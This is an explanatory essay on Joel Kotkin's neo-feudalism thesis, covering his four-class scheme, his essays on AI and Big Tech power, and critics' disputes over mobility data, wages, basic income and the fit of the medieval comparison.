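# Reception and criticism of Joel Kotkin's neo-feudalism thesis

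## Kotkin's argument and the two meanings of feudalism

Joel Kotkin uses "neo-feudalism" to mean a social order in which a few very rich people and an allied educated elite hold most of the wealth and influence, while the middle class loses its property and workers lose the chance to acquire any. Kotkin is an American urban studies scholar, former journalist and fellow at Chapman University. His book *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (Encounter Books, May 2020) develops the account of American classes he gave in *The New Class Conflict* (2014). Conservative and libertarian reviewers have disputed his argument, as have readers who know medieval history, and left-wing writers such as Jodi Dean and Yanis Varoufakis hold rival theories of a new feudalism.

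According to National Review's *The New Feudalism*, Kotkin warned in 2013 that California had split into four classes: oligarchs, clerisy, yeomanry and serfs. His 2020 book extends this division to much of the developed world. In the Hoover Institution's 2022 podcast interview *Joel Kotkin On America's Neo-Feudalism*, he described himself as more of a liberal and the book as "more Marxist than conservative". He was referring to Marx's analysis of capitalist society, and he thinks Marx's proposals for changing it were terrible.

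### From monopoly to dependence

Kotkin's argument starts with his description of web business in *America's Drift toward Feudalism* (American Affairs, 2019) as a natural monopoly, a market that one large supplier can serve better or more cheaply than several competing ones. Online services tend to become natural monopolies because every new user makes a network or marketplace more useful to the rest. Kotkin says Google, Facebook and Microsoft hold 80 to 90 percent of their key markets. A firm in that position can squeeze its suppliers and keep rivals small or buy them. In the Hoover interview, Kotkin complained that some founders now start companies simply to sell them to one of the giants.

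Wealth then gathers with the owners of these firms, the oligarchs, who take the place of the medieval nobility. Kotkin credits them with seeing openings that bookshops and film studios missed, and does not think they stole their wealth. He compares them to the first feudal lords, who he says were the strongest barbarians after Rome fell. He objects that once the oligarchs had won their markets, they no longer had to compete for them and could use their money to buy newspapers and make films, which gave them a say in what other people read and watch.

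In Kotkin's scheme, this ruling class depends on the clerisy to justify it. The clerisy includes academics, journalists, scientists, heads of foundations and others who shape opinion. David Kopp (2020) notes in *Kotkin, Neo-Feudalism* that Kotkin borrows the word from the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge. Kotkin argues that the clerisy teaches environmentalism and deference to experts, much as the medieval clergy taught people to accept their station, and that it shuts out dissenters. He thinks the cost of green policy falls mainly on the working and middle classes, while the rich buy carbon credits. He likens these credits to indulgences, the remissions of punishment for sin that the medieval Church came to sell.

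The size of the clerisy is unclear. Kotkin cites Michael Lind, who puts a comparable "overclass" at about 15 percent of the American workforce, and Charles Murray, who counts roughly 2.4 million people at the top of law, government, universities and the media. In a workforce of around 160 million, Lind's group is about ten times the size of Murray's. The larger group includes schoolteachers and salaried doctors, few of whom rule over anyone. The clerisy's lower boundary is also unclear. In *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism*, his own summary of the book, Kotkin puts lawyers and consultants in the clerisy but "private-sector oriented professionals" in the yeomanry, so a lawyer in private practice could belong to either.

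The yeomanry is the property-owning middle class, including small business owners and skilled workers. Its decline is the step Kotkin cares about most, because he believes that democracy depends on a large class of property owners. He mainly blames housing costs, but also foreign competition and the loss of small firms. Among Americans aged 25 to 34, home ownership fell from 45.4 percent in 2000 to 37 percent in 2016. In *Our Neo-Feudal Future* (2021), Kotkin also cites Pew Research Center data to argue that the yeomanry shrank from 61 percent of the population in 1971 to about half. But Pew sorts people by household income, while Kotkin defines the class by property, so the home ownership figures are better evidence for his point.

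People who fall out of the yeomanry, or never get into it, become the new serfs. They rent their homes, many work irregular hours for platforms or warehouses, and their children are less likely than earlier generations to out-earn their parents. Kotkin calls the yeomanry and the new serfs together the Third Estate, the old French name for everyone outside the nobility and clergy.

The last step is dependence on transfers. Kotkin expects the oligarchs to accept a generous welfare state, perhaps with a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), because it would keep the peace and leave ownership unchanged. He calls this "oligarchical socialism". Adam Wakeling, an Australian lawyer and historian, questions the phrase in Quillette's *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020) because the oligarchs still support private enterprise and free trade. Kotkin's best evidence about their intentions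 is second-hand. In *The Anti-AI Backlash is Building Against Tech Oligarchs Playing God* (2026), he cites Greg Ferenstein, who interviewed 147 founders of internet companies almost a decade earlier. They expected a small group of very talented people to generate a growing share of wealth, and everyone else to live on gig work and government aid. The interviews show what some founders expected, but they are weaker evidence of what those founders have since worked for, or of how most people now live. In 2019, Kotkin also expected the oligarchs and the clerisy to fight over who would pay for the welfare state.

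### The figures behind it

Most of the evidence Kotkin offered around 2020 concerns the concentration of income and wealth. His most striking figure is that the top 1 percent of Americans received 4.9 percent of the growth in national income from 1945 to 1973, but more than half in a later period. Kotkin, in both 2019 and 2021, dated that period to the two decades after 1973, whereas Wakeling's review dates it to the present.

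The figure is also easy to misread as meaning that the top 1 percent receive half of all income, when it measures their share of income growth. Suppose a country earns 100 and its richest 1 percent earn 10 of that. If total income rises to 110 and the richest 1 percent receive 6 of the extra 10, they have captured 60 percent of the growth, but their share of all income has risen from 10 percent to about 14.5 percent. That is still a large change, and it compounds if it continues for decades.

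Kotkin's most literal parallel with the Middle Ages is land ownership. The hundred largest private landowners in the United States increased their holdings by nearly half, from 27 million acres in 2007 to 40.2 million in 2017. But the country has about 2.3 billion acres of land, so their share rose from a little over 1 percent to a little under 2 percent. Kotkin's worry about concentrated ownership is more plausible in parts of the American West, where public agencies own much of the land and a few very large private estates can leave local people with little to buy.

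Kotkin measures California's inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from zero, where everyone has the same, to one, where a single person has everything. The state's figure was 0.49, closer to those of Guatemala and Honduras than to those of Canada or Norway. He also reports that the 400 richest Americans owned more than 185 million of their fellow citizens combined. That comparison depends heavily on how little the 185 million own after subtracting their debts, which fits Kotkin's focus on people without property.

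None of these numbers is specific to feudalism, since a capitalist country can be this unequal. Kotkin himself told his Hoover interviewer that the nearest American precedent was the Gilded Age, the period of industrial monopolies in the late nineteenth century. He therefore needs a definition of feudalism to argue that this inequality is feudal.

### Two things the word can mean

Kotkin takes his definition of feudalism from the French historian Marc Bloch. As Kopp quotes it, the definition has four parts: a steep social hierarchy, a web of personal obligations that ties subordinates to superiors, closed classes, and "a permanent serflike status" for most people. Kotkin admits that the new version has no knights or vassals. The inequality figures are relevant to the hierarchy, and falling mobility to the closed classes. Personal obligation is harder to find in a modern economy. Kotkin's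 nearest equivalents are the technology companies' foreign workers, whom he calls indentured servants, and employees who live in housing their company built. The foreign workers are the stronger example, at least where their right to stay in the country depends on their employer.

Bloch's list of feudalism's features included the subjection of peasants, but it also included the fragmentation of royal authority, which is missing from the four-part version in Kotkin's book. Macmillan's *Terms of History*, a page from a history textbook, contrasts Bloch's broad usage with that of F. L. Ganshof, who reserved the word for lords, the vassals who fought for them, and the fiefs (usually grants of land) that vassals received in return. Ganshof's definition leaves out peasants, so Kotkin could hardly have built on it. Some historians would drop the word "feudalism" altogether.

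The missing item matters because it is central to one of the two meanings of feudalism. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov distinguishes them in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*.

In the first sense, which Marxists favour, feudalism is an economic system marked by income taken by political means, through force and legal privilege. Peasants had their own tools and animals and the use of common land, and they largely ran their own farming, which the lord had little reason to improve. He openly took part of what they produced, by custom or law, and could use violence if they refused. Under capitalism, by contrast, workers lack the means to feed themselves and must sell their labour for a wage. The employer gains through a contract that both sides have formally agreed to, without having to seize anything.

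The second sense is political, and Morozov attributes it to most non-Marxist historians. In this sense, feudalism means that private persons hold powers that would otherwise belong to a public authority, such as the power to judge disputes, demand service and make rules for those beneath them. The Marxist historian Perry Anderson also described this splitting of authority among landholders, which is usually called parcellated sovereignty. A citizen, who lives under general laws and can appeal against a decision, is the opposite of a feudal subject.

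The two meanings require different evidence. Anyone claiming that the feudal economic system has returned has to show that today's great fortunes come from rent, meaning income from controlling access to something others need, and that rent differs in kind from the profit a firm makes by producing and selling goods in competition. Even that would leave a difference to explain, because platforms do not use armed force to collect their fees. Anyone making the political claim has to show that companies now exercise powers that states have lost, which data on income shares cannot establish. Morozov also points to the more modest option of using "refeudalization" when one feudal feature recurs, without claiming that the whole order has come back.

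Kotkin's book uses feudalism in both senses. His account of natural monopolies fits the first, his complaints about control of information fit the second, and the closed classes he takes from Bloch fit either. Using both senses broadens the thesis, but it also means that critics can reject it for largely unrelated reasons.

### The 2026 essay on AI

The 2019 article gave artificial intelligence a minor role, as one of several things that would devalue labour and leave people more reliant on the state. By September 2024 Kotkin had given it a much larger one. In *How AI will embolden the tyranny of Big Tech* (2024), he argued that earlier shifts in computing had let newcomers such as Google overtake IBM and AT&T, but that AI would not. Developing AI takes huge amounts of money and cloud computing, and the existing giants had both, including two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure. The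 only relative newcomer he could name was Nvidia.

The same essay is hard to reconcile with his four classes. Kotkin expected AI to hurt accountants, programmers and screenwriters, and thought that welders and electricians might do well. If so, the technology that enriches the oligarchs also hurts part of the clerisy that is supposed to defend them, and favours skilled workers whom he counts among the declining yeomanry.

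*AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future*, which Kotkin wrote for the British online magazine spiked in October 2026, focuses on political power. He begins with a private dinner at which the heads of large technology companies joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Kotkin thinks that outside China these companies have more power than elected governments, and that the press had the relationship backwards when it saw the businessmen as courting the politicians. He compares the politicians to King John, whose barons forced him to accept limits on royal power in the Magna Carta of 1215, and adds that no new Magna Carta is coming. A year earlier, in New Geography's *Gavin Newsom's American Dystopia*, he had imagined a new Magna Carta in which a future President Newsom makes a deal with ten technology and finance firms and introduces a basic income to prevent a revolt.

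With King John, Kotkin moves firmly to the political sense of feudalism, which requires different evidence. He relies partly on the claim that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each "worth more" than Italy or Canada. This compares a company's stock market value, which reflects all its expected future profits, with what a country produces in a single year, and it shows little about who can overrule whom. His remark that a "clearly cowed" Trump has called for only light supervision of AI, which most of the oligarchs wanted, is more relevant. But a president may prefer light regulation for his own reasons, and one favourable policy is weak evidence that he is no longer in charge.

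Kotkin allows that some AI companies may join the elite but says the existing tech giants largely own many of them. He expects the giants to survive when the stock market bubble bursts because they have secure income from other businesses. To support the ownership claim, he quotes an analyst in *MIT Technology Review*: "There is no AI without Big Tech." The article dates from December 2023, nearly three years before his essay, a long time in the AI industry.

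He also disputes the common view that the technology industry has moved to the right under Trump. He says some defence and space companies have, but the industry's staff still lean heavily towards the Democrats. Employees of leading AI firms had given the party $2 million so far in 2026, almost ten times what they gave Republicans. Those donations are evidence about employees, while the oligarchs in his scheme are the owners. Kotkin answers this by citing Jim Wunderman, a former head of the Bay Area Council, who says that chief executives go along with their staff even when they disagree because they "fear their employees".

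## Conservative and libertarian reviews: populism, wages and remedies

Conservative and libertarian reviewers mostly welcomed *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism*, and some trusted it more because Kotkin had come from the left. In The American Conservative's *The Quiet Return of Feudalism*, Jorge González-Gallarza found his alarm more credible coming from an "old-school progressive". That label may be out of date, since David Sarias Rodríguez, reviewing the book for the Spanish journal *Historia y Política* in 2022, notes that Kotkin says he has moved from the moderate left to an independent centre-right. James Burnham and the neoconservatives had made similar shifts before him.

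Sarias Rodríguez traces Kotkin's wish to restrain monopolies and protect workers from globalisation to the old, class-based left, his suspicion of state power to liberalism, and his emphasis on family, hard work and local associations to conservatism. Sarias Rodríguez thinks this mixture is reason enough to read a book he otherwise finds alarmist and a little superficial. The mixture also helps explain why readers who disagree with each other could all like the book. A nationalist can agree with Kotkin about factories moving to China, and a libertarian about regulation in California.

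The Claremont Review of Books pairs the book with *The New Class War* by Michael Lind, whose estimate of the American "overclass" Kotkin uses. Lind mainly blames arbitrage, in which companies move production to countries with low wages and few rules. Computers let firms supervise factories from another continent, and American factory towns lost their jobs along with the clubs and political ties that had given workers some influence. Lind's account supports Kotkin's picture of a divided society but suggests a different cause. It doesn't require monopoly, because firms in a fully competitive market can also move factories abroad.

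In Quillette, Adam Wakeling credits Kotkin with explaining the power of elites without inventing a conspiracy. He doubts that the technology oligarchs planned to become as powerful as they did, which fits Kotkin's own account of natural monopolies. Wakeling is less sure about the cultural half of the argument, and points out that company boards' support for progressive causes isn't why someone in New York with three casual jobs is struggling.

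The 2020 pandemic shaped many of the reviews. John Loftus of National Review read Kotkin's book as a guide to that year's lockdowns and riots and said it deserved more readers, in a piece that RealClearBooks excerpted as *A New Book Warns of Our 'Neo-Feudal' Future* (2020). In the *University Bookman*, Robert Grant Price pointed to Jeff Bezos, whose fortune reached $200 billion while governments were closing small businesses. Kotkin made the same point in his preface to the 2023 paperback, although he conceded that the technology giants' earnings may have fallen since. Large online firms clearly benefited from the pandemic, but gains made in an emergency are weak evidence of a lasting social order.

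Price places the book in a growing literature by conservative and liberal writers who have lost faith in globalisation. Support from the left is less evident. The labour scholar John Russo called the book "essential and critical", but in a publisher's blurb, reprinted by the bookseller The Nile. Most of the book's cross-party appeal consists of right-wing readers praising an author who used to be on the other side.

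### Earning more than one's parents

The reviewers' main factual dispute with Kotkin is about living standards. He reports that about 90 percent of Americans born in the early 1940s earned more than their parents, against 50 percent of those born in the 1980s. The figures come from *The fading American dream* (2017), by Raj Chetty, David Grusky and colleagues, who compared children's pre-tax family income at age 30 with their parents' at about the same age.

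For people born in the early 1980s, the researchers had tax records linking more than 10 million parents and children. For older generations, they had no such records, so they took incomes from censuses and surveys and assumed that children had moved up and down the income ranking in the same pattern as the later group. The assumption hardly matters for those born in 1940, because under any plausible pattern at least 84 percent of them out-earned their parents. Incomes had grown so fast that a child born in 1940 to parents at the 80th percentile only had to reach the 14th percentile of their own generation to out-earn them, compared with the 74th for a child born in 1980.

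Richard Reinsch, in Law & Liberty's *The New Road to Serfdom*, replies that people born in the 1940s could easily out-earn their fathers, who had worked through the Great Depression. He has a point about the starting date. According to the survey *Intergenerational Mobility over Two Centuries*, the chance of out-earning one's parents rose in the decades before 1940 and has fallen since, so Kotkin begins near a peak. But the share of people who out-earned their parents kept falling, from about 80 percent of those born in 1950 to 60 percent of those born in 1968 and 50 percent of those born in 1980. The Depression can't explain this continued decline, because the parents of the later groups were earning in the prosperous decades after the war.

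Reinsch also cites the economist Michael Strain, who wrote *The American Dream Is Not Dead* and found that 79 percent of sons raised in the poorest fifth of families out-earn their fathers. This is compatible with Kotkin's 50 percent, which covers children from all families, because a low income is easier to exceed. Chetty and colleagues also found that 70 percent of children born in 1980 to parents at the 10th income percentile did better than their parents, compared with 45 percent of those born to parents in the middle.

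Strain's figure for everyone makes a fairer comparison. In *America Is an Upwardly Mobile Society*, he reports that 73 percent of Americans in their 40s had higher family incomes, adjusted for household size, than their parents had at that age. He used a University of Michigan survey that has followed the same families since 1968. But the people he studied were in their 40s between 2013 and 2017, so they were born between about 1964 and 1977, before the 1980s generation that Kotkin is worried about.

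Scott Winship, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, has studied that generation. In FREOPP's *Why Are Fewer Adults Surpassing Their Parents' Incomes?*, he admitted that he hadn't wanted to believe Chetty's result but accepted that the decline was real. He thought the share surpassing their parents was at least two-thirds, rather than Chetty's 50 percent. In Civitas' *The American Dream Is Not a Coin Flip* (2025), he extended the estimates to 2023. Using Chetty's original method, he found that the share of 30-year-olds doing better than their parents fell to 49 percent in 2019 and recovered to 57 percent by 2023. His results for 40-year-olds in 2023, who were born around 1983, depend heavily on how he measures income and prices.

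| Estimate | People and age | Income | Price index | Share above parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chetty and colleagues, headline | Born 1984, at 30 | Family, before tax | Consumer price index (research series) | 50% |
| Chetty and colleagues, sons and fathers | Born 1984, at 30 | Individual | Same | 41% |
| Chetty and colleagues, combined adjustments | Born 1984, at 30 | Family, after tax and benefits, adjusted for size | Same, less 0.8 points a year | 72% |
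| Strain | In their 40s, 2013–2017 | Family, with cash benefits, adjusted for size | Not named | 73% |
| Civitas (Winship) | Age 40 in 2023 | Family, before tax | Consumer price index (research series) | 56% |
| Civitas (Winship) | Age 40 in 2023 | Family, before tax, adjusted for size | Personal consumption expenditures index | 69% |

So Chetty and colleagues could get close to Strain's number by changing their method, but the share still fell with every change they tried. With the combined adjustments, it falls from 96 percent for people born in 1940 to 72 percent for those born in 1984. For sons compared with their fathers, it falls from 95 to 41 percent. Kotkin is right that the odds have worsened, but "half" is near the low end of reasonable estimates.

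The usual argument for adjusting income for family size is that $80,000 goes further among three people than among five. But Kotkin thinks high housing costs are one reason people have fewer children. If he is right, some of what the adjustment counts as a gain in living standards comes from people having smaller families than they wanted.

A fall in the share of children who out-earn their parents doesn't show that Kotkin's oligarchs are responsible. Chetty and colleagues tested two explanations by simulation. If the economy had grown as fast for people born in 1980 as it did for those born in 1940, with today's inequality, 62 percent would have out-earned their parents. If growth had stayed slow but been shared as evenly as before, 80 percent would have. That favours Kotkin's emphasis on concentration at the top. Winship's reanalysis, *Was Rising Inequality Behind Falling Absolute Mobility?*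 (2022), questions the result. Yonatan Berman, in *The Long Run Evolution of Absolute Intergenerational Mobility*, found a decline in all ten rich countries he studied, and slower growth was the main cause in most of them.

### Wages and the choice of price index

Reinsch also uses pay data against Kotkin, citing Strain's finding that since 1990 inflation-adjusted wages have risen by 34 percent for production and non-supervisory workers and by 24 percent for the median worker. In *Rumors of the Death of the American Dream Are Greatly Exaggerated*, a Law & Liberty interview with Reinsch, Strain estimates that the first group makes up about 80 percent of all workers. Pay at the 10th percentile rose slightly faster, by 36 percent.

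These figures refute the claim that most workers have gained nothing for a generation. But wage growth was slow, at just under 1 percent a year for production and non-supervisory workers and about 0.7 percent at the median. Wages can also rise while the richest 1 percent take most of the growth in income, which is what Kotkin's most striking figure describes.

Whether wages have stagnated depends largely on the starting year. Strain agrees that typical wages stagnated or fell from the early 1970s to the early 1990s. The columnist E. J. Dionne accused him of cherry-picking by leaving those years out. Strain answered that few people working in 2020 had been working fifty years earlier, and that politicians who speak of decades of stagnation are talking to people about their own pay. That is a fair reply to those politicians, but it works less well against Kotkin, who asks whether the broad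 prosperity of the post-war decades ended. Answering that question requires including the years when wages stagnated or fell.

The choice of price index matters more over longer periods because small annual differences compound. The consumer price index usually shows higher inflation than the personal consumption expenditures index, which allows more for people switching to cheaper goods when prices change. In a hypothetical case, a wage rises from $4 to $28 an hour over fifty years. If prices rise 3.7 percent a year, they end up 6.15 times as high, and the worker can buy 14 percent more than at the start. At 3.0 percent a year, prices end up 4.38 times as high, and the worker can buy 60 percent more.

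Winship's estimate of growth in the typical American hourly wage from 1973 to 2023 depends heavily on the price index. It is 2 percent with an older index, 14 percent with the one Chetty used, and 60 percent with one Winship designed himself. He defends his own index partly by showing that it matches opinion polls, in which about three-quarters of Americans who gave a clear answer said they were better off than their parents. But people may remember their parents' finances badly, so the polls are a weak test of a price index. For the period since 1990, the choice of index matters much less, and Strain finds wage growth with either of the standard indexes.

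Household income has risen faster than wages, with considerable help from the government. William Luther's review of Strain's book for the Independent Institute reports that the median household's market income rose by 21 percent between 1990 and 2016, while its income after public benefits and federal taxes rose by 44 percent. Strain sees this as progress. Kotkin could reply that it also shows the growing dependence on transfers he warned about. Reinsch raised a similar worry in the interview, asking how such payments affect people's sense of independence. But the benefits include Social Security and Medicare, which retired people paid towards during their working lives, so it would be odd to treat drawing them as a sign of serfdom.

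Newer data also only partly fit each side's case. Corinth and Larrimore (2026), in *Has Generational Progress Stalled?*, compared the household incomes of five American generations at ages 36 to 40, using data up to 2023. After taxes and benefits, the median for Millennials was 20 percent higher than for Generation X. The gain over the previous generation had been 36 percent for the Silent Generation, born before the end of the Second World War, 26 percent for the Baby Boomers and 16 percent for Generation X. Millennials were also 15 percent ahead of Generation X in market income, so benefits explain only part of their progress.

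Corinth and Larrimore attribute the slowdown mainly to women's working hours, which stopped rising. Women in each of the two older generations worked over 40 percent more than women in the generation before them, but later increases were only 1 to 4 percent. That is a problem for Kotkin's explanation, because a family can gain only once from a second person taking a job, whoever owns the technology companies. But they also found that the gains of Millennials under 30 came largely from greater reliance on their parents, which is close to what worries Kotkin.

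Kotkin defines his middle class by property, which none of these studies measures. A family can earn more than the previous generation and still be unable to buy a house. Angelo (2026), in *A study finds escaping your income bracket no longer means building wealth*, reports research suggesting that parents' wealth now matters more than a person's own pay. If that holds up, it supports Kotkin better than the income figures do, and his critics' best evidence would address a claim about wages but do little to refute his claim about ownership.

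### Kling on the evidence

Arnold Kling, an economist reviewing the book for the free-market website Econlib, complains that Kotkin presents only one side of this dispute. He names Strain and Russ Roberts as writers Kotkin should have answered. He also says the many notes make the book look more scholarly than it is, since they often cite phrases from journalists and commentators instead of research. The same notes, which fill ninety pages against 172 pages of text, had impressed Price. Sarias Rodríguez, like Kling, describes the sources as mainly journalistic.

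In the opening chapter, which Encounter Books has put online, Kotkin presents a striking American trend as a global one. He writes that the richest 0.1 percent of the world's population raised their share of global wealth from 7 percent in 1978 to 22 percent in 2012, but the paper he cites, by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, is about wealth in the United States, as its title makes clear. In another *University Bookman* review, Casey Chalk repeats the figure as global and attributes it to the top 1 percent, a group ten times as large.

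Despite all this, Kling finds Kotkin's thesis that the bourgeoisie is in decline "persuasive and disturbing". He argues that people without credentials have fewer ways to reach the top, since many company leaders in the 1950s had only finished high school and many now have graduate degrees. He had also expected the internet to help small firms by reducing their need for physical capital, but five companies came to dominate it. Neither point has much to do with wages, so someone who accepts all of Strain's figures could still agree with both.

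### Basic income and the missing programme

Reviewers disagree more about universal basic income than about anything else Kotkin writes on policy. In a passage that Chronicles quotes, he grants that redistribution would meet people's material needs but expects it to leave them with "a serflike future of rented apartments and frozen prospects".

González-Gallarza instead fears that a basic income would let graduates drift into work of little use to anyone while the self-sufficient lower middle class paid for it. He cites Spain, where critics mocked the government's 2020 version as *la paguita*, or pocket money. He gives no figures on what recipients did with their time, so the example shows little more than that some people disliked the policy.

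Wakeling replies to Kotkin that living on a basic income is "surely better than starving". That is hard to dispute if the jobs really have gone, but Kotkin wants policies that would prevent their loss. They disagree partly about what makes a person dependent. A guaranteed income might make it easier for a worker to leave a bad employer, and so make the worker less like a serf in at least one respect. Kotkin's worry about dependence is more convincing if the payment is small, rents absorb most of it and a government close to the oligarchs can cut it.

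Several reviewers say Kotkin offers little alternative. The book closes with a "Manifesto for the Third Estate", which Kling says merely restates the problem and Price calls "unfortunately brief". Wakeling agrees with the aim of expanding opportunity but can't see how to achieve it without government subsidies for jobs or small businesses. He considers one other route, protecting old jobs by making the economy less efficient, and compares it to smashing mechanical looms. Chalk finds more detailed proposals, including well-paid careers that don't require several technical degrees, wider home ownership, and practical climate measures such as sea walls and desalination plants. He still thinks the solutions are incomplete because Kotkin never explains what a good human life consists of.

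Sarias Rodríguez gives the fullest list of Kotkin's remedies. He reads the book as calling for stronger regulation of the technology monopolies, reform of globalisation, and some Keynesian redistribution to restore the welfare states of the late twentieth century. Kotkin also wants a stronger civil society, limits on state power and markets open to new competitors. The charge that he has no remedies is therefore overstated, although these are aims more than policies, and some of them conflict. A government strong enough to discipline Google and redistribute income would not obviously be limited, and Kotkin would have to explain why his redistribution wouldn't create the dependence he fears from a basic income.

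Monopoly policy is one area where the remedies lack detail. Chalk's review repeats Kotkin's figure that American antitrust actions have fallen by 61 percent since the early 1980s, which suggests that Kotkin wants more of them. But if online markets are natural monopolies, as he argues, another dominant network may simply replace one that is broken up. Regulating prices and rivals' access to the network would fit his diagnosis better.

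## Objections from medieval history and from technology

Kotkin's remedies leave unclear whether he wants a stronger or weaker government, and his comparison with the Middle Ages is similarly unclear. Adam Wakeling, in Quillette, isn't sure that the society Kotkin describes is feudal, because Kotkin seems to expect the state to grow stronger. Kotkin warns of governments that make people dependent on welfare and watch them with new technology, as he thinks China already does. Sarias Rodríguez finds it confusing to describe a potentially totalitarian state with a word that usually refers to public power in private hands.

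Kotkin's partial answer is that the technology oligarchs build the surveillance tools. But even when a government buys its software from a company, only the government can arrest people. In November 2020, a few months after the book came out, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, then one of China's richest men. The word "feudal" better fits Kotkin's 2026 essay for spiked, where he argues that technology firms have become more powerful than every state except China. But that exception means the feudal description doesn't apply to China, which had been his example of where the West was heading.

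Sarias Rodríguez also objects that Kotkin merges two periods, using "feudalism" sometimes for the medieval order and sometimes for the absolute monarchies that came after it. Sarias Rodríguez thinks the term ends up meaning little more than rigid classes and a wide gap between rich and poor. The book's cover image also comes from the later period. Jorge González-Gallarza notes in The American Conservative that it is an engraving of a nobleman and a priest riding on a peasant's back, printed two months before the storming of the Bastille in 1789. By then, French kings had spent generations taking power away from the nobility.

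Sarias Rodríguez thinks the late nineteenth century would have been a better comparison, since the American Gilded Age and late Victorian Britain both had disruptive technology, growing polarisation and monopolists. He suspects that Kotkin preferred the Middle Ages because they sell more books. A comparison with the Gilded Age would give readers more reason to think that ordinary politics can deal with the oligarchs. Serfdom lasted for centuries in much of Europe, but within a few decades of the Gilded Age the United States had antitrust laws and a federal income tax.

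González-Gallarza defends the comparison by saying that Kotkin describes feudalism at an "embryonic stage". Medieval feudalism took centuries to form after the fall of Rome. The Church at first restrained kings and only later became their ally, and workers on rural estates hardly noticed that they were becoming serfs. An early stage would explain why Kotkin's oligarchs and clerisy still disagree at times. But this defense also makes the thesis hard to test, because any missing feature may not have appeared yet. It also doesn't explain the difference in the role of the state, since medieval lords gained their powers as central authority broke down, while Kotkin expects central authority to grow.

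### Cities, children and closed classes

Bradford Littlejohn, president of the Davenant Institute, reviewed Kotkin's book for American Reformer in *The Specter of a New Serfdom*. He finds some of Kotkin's parallels fairly convincing, including the power of a few rich people and the decline in mobility, but thinks others are strained. Kotkin reports that fifteen cities hold about 11 percent of the world's wealth, and treats "superstar cities" such as New York and Shanghai as part of a feudal geography. Littlejohn replies that this concentration of wealth, power and people in cities is among the least feudal features of modern society. Medieval lords drew most of their income from the countryside, and in many parts of Europe a serf who lived in a town for a year and a day became free.

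González-Gallarza concedes that cities have now taken the place of rural estates, but adds that they no longer offer ambitious people a way up because housing and childcare cost too much. He may well be right that cities have become worse in this way, but that does not make them medieval.

Kotkin also writes that the neo-feudal city has few children and seems to put people off having them. Littlejohn points out that medieval societies had high infant mortality, but no reputation for low birth rates. Many medieval people stayed celibate, but for religious reasons. Littlejohn blames pornography for the troubled relations between young men and women today, but offers no evidence.

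The medieval comparison works better for closed classes. Reinsch, in Law & Liberty, doubts that they exist in America, because only a third of sons from the richest fifth of families stay in that fifth. If birth made no difference, 20 percent would stay, so these sons do have an advantage, though a much smaller one than a duke's heir had. The richest fifth is also too large a group to show whether the few families at the very top keep their position.

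Kotkin has better evidence from elite universities. Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale enrol more students from the top 1 percent of families by income than from the bottom 60 percent, and Kotkin argues that the clerisy is becoming more hereditary. That would make it less like the medieval clergy, who were not supposed to marry and had to recruit from lay families.

Medieval classes also had a basis in law. Nobles had legal privileges, and a serf often needed the lord's permission to leave the manor. Reinsch notes that today's oligarchs have no special legal status, though he calls even that debatable. Kotkin concedes that knights and vassals are missing today, but the lack of legal serfdom is a bigger difference, because badly treated workers, apart from some on employer-tied visas, are legally free to leave.

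### How static the Middle Ages were

Kotkin uses the Middle Ages as a warning about stagnation. According to Law & Liberty, he describes medieval society as static and under Catholic orthodoxy, with a paralysed economy and population. Reinsch thinks the stagnation was an illusion. He cites *Law and Revolution*, in which the legal historian Harold Berman traced the Western legal tradition back to the Church's struggle for independence from kings in the eleventh and twelfth centuries. Reinsch adds that medieval England had representation, the rule of law and limits on monarchy, while much of European politics from the sixteenth century on was absolutist.

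Population figures also support Reinsch. By most estimates, Europe's population roughly doubled between 1000 and 1300, before famine and plague reduced it. But he accepts Kotkin's larger point about the economy, since growth in England and the Netherlands took off only in the late eighteenth century.

Kotkin's comparison of today's politicians with King John is awkward given this history. The barons who forced Magna Carta on the king were feudal lords, so one of the most famous limits on government came from the kind of private power that Kotkin fears. If the oligarchs are the barons, a new Magna Carta would be a list of concessions to them, and it's strange for Kotkin to regret that none is coming. He may only mean that nobody will impose limits on the oligarchs, but then they correspond to both the barons and the king in his comparison.

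Kopp finds Kotkin confused about whether feudalism returned or never left. Kotkin begins by saying that it is "making a comeback", but he also writes of "the persistence of feudal attitudes" in the modern era. Kopp likens the second view to that of Voltaire, who called feudalism a very old form that survived in three-quarters of the hemisphere. The difference affects Kotkin's account of technology, because a return would need a cause, and online monopolies are a candidate. If feudalism never left, the technology companies have merely joined an old hierarchy that could outlast them.

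### Doubts about the word, and the defence that it is a metaphor

Some medievalists doubt that there was a single feudal system to compare anything with. In *The Tyranny of a Construct* (1974), Elizabeth Brown argued that later scholars had invented feudalism to simplify a varied past. She thought historians who begin with a model tend to notice evidence that fits it and treat the rest as exceptions, and she wanted scholars to stop using the term. In *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994), Susan Reynolds examined evidence from France, Italy, England and Germany. She concluded that the textbook picture, in which nobles held land in return for military service, owed much to lawyers of the twelfth century and later and fitted earlier centuries badly.

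Kotkin's definition doesn't rely on fiefs, so Reynolds's work does little to weaken his thesis. Brown's criticism is more serious. Kotkin takes a list of features from Marc Bloch and looks for modern matches, which makes it easy to count company housing as evidence and overlook the greater strength of the modern state.

The host of Kotkin's Hoover Institution interview, who had taught pre-modern Japanese history at Yale, told him that many people considered Japan much more feudal than Europe ever was. Kotkin agreed that Japan was more uniform and said that Europe was bigger. But variation within medieval Europe makes it less useful as a single model.

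Sarias Rodríguez is the harshest reviewer of Kotkin's history, which he says wouldn't survive the scrutiny of a moderately interested undergraduate. But he accepts neo-feudalism as a metaphor useful for describing modern societies. He compares the book to Francis Fukuyama's *The End of History* and Samuel Huntington's *The Clash of Civilizations*, which became influential even though Fukuyama was amateurish about history and Huntington was vague about what a civilisation is.

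Treating neo-feudalism as a metaphor answers several objections. The metaphor doesn't depend on knights, rural estates or high birth rates, or on historians agreeing that feudalism existed, just as calling a boss a tyrant doesn't require much knowledge of ancient Greece.

The objection about the state is harder to avoid, because a metaphor about power should at least make clear who is gaining it. Readers will want a stronger public authority if they fear private lords, but a weaker one if they fear the Chinese state. The Gilded Age is also still a problem for Kotkin, since it would be a closer metaphor.

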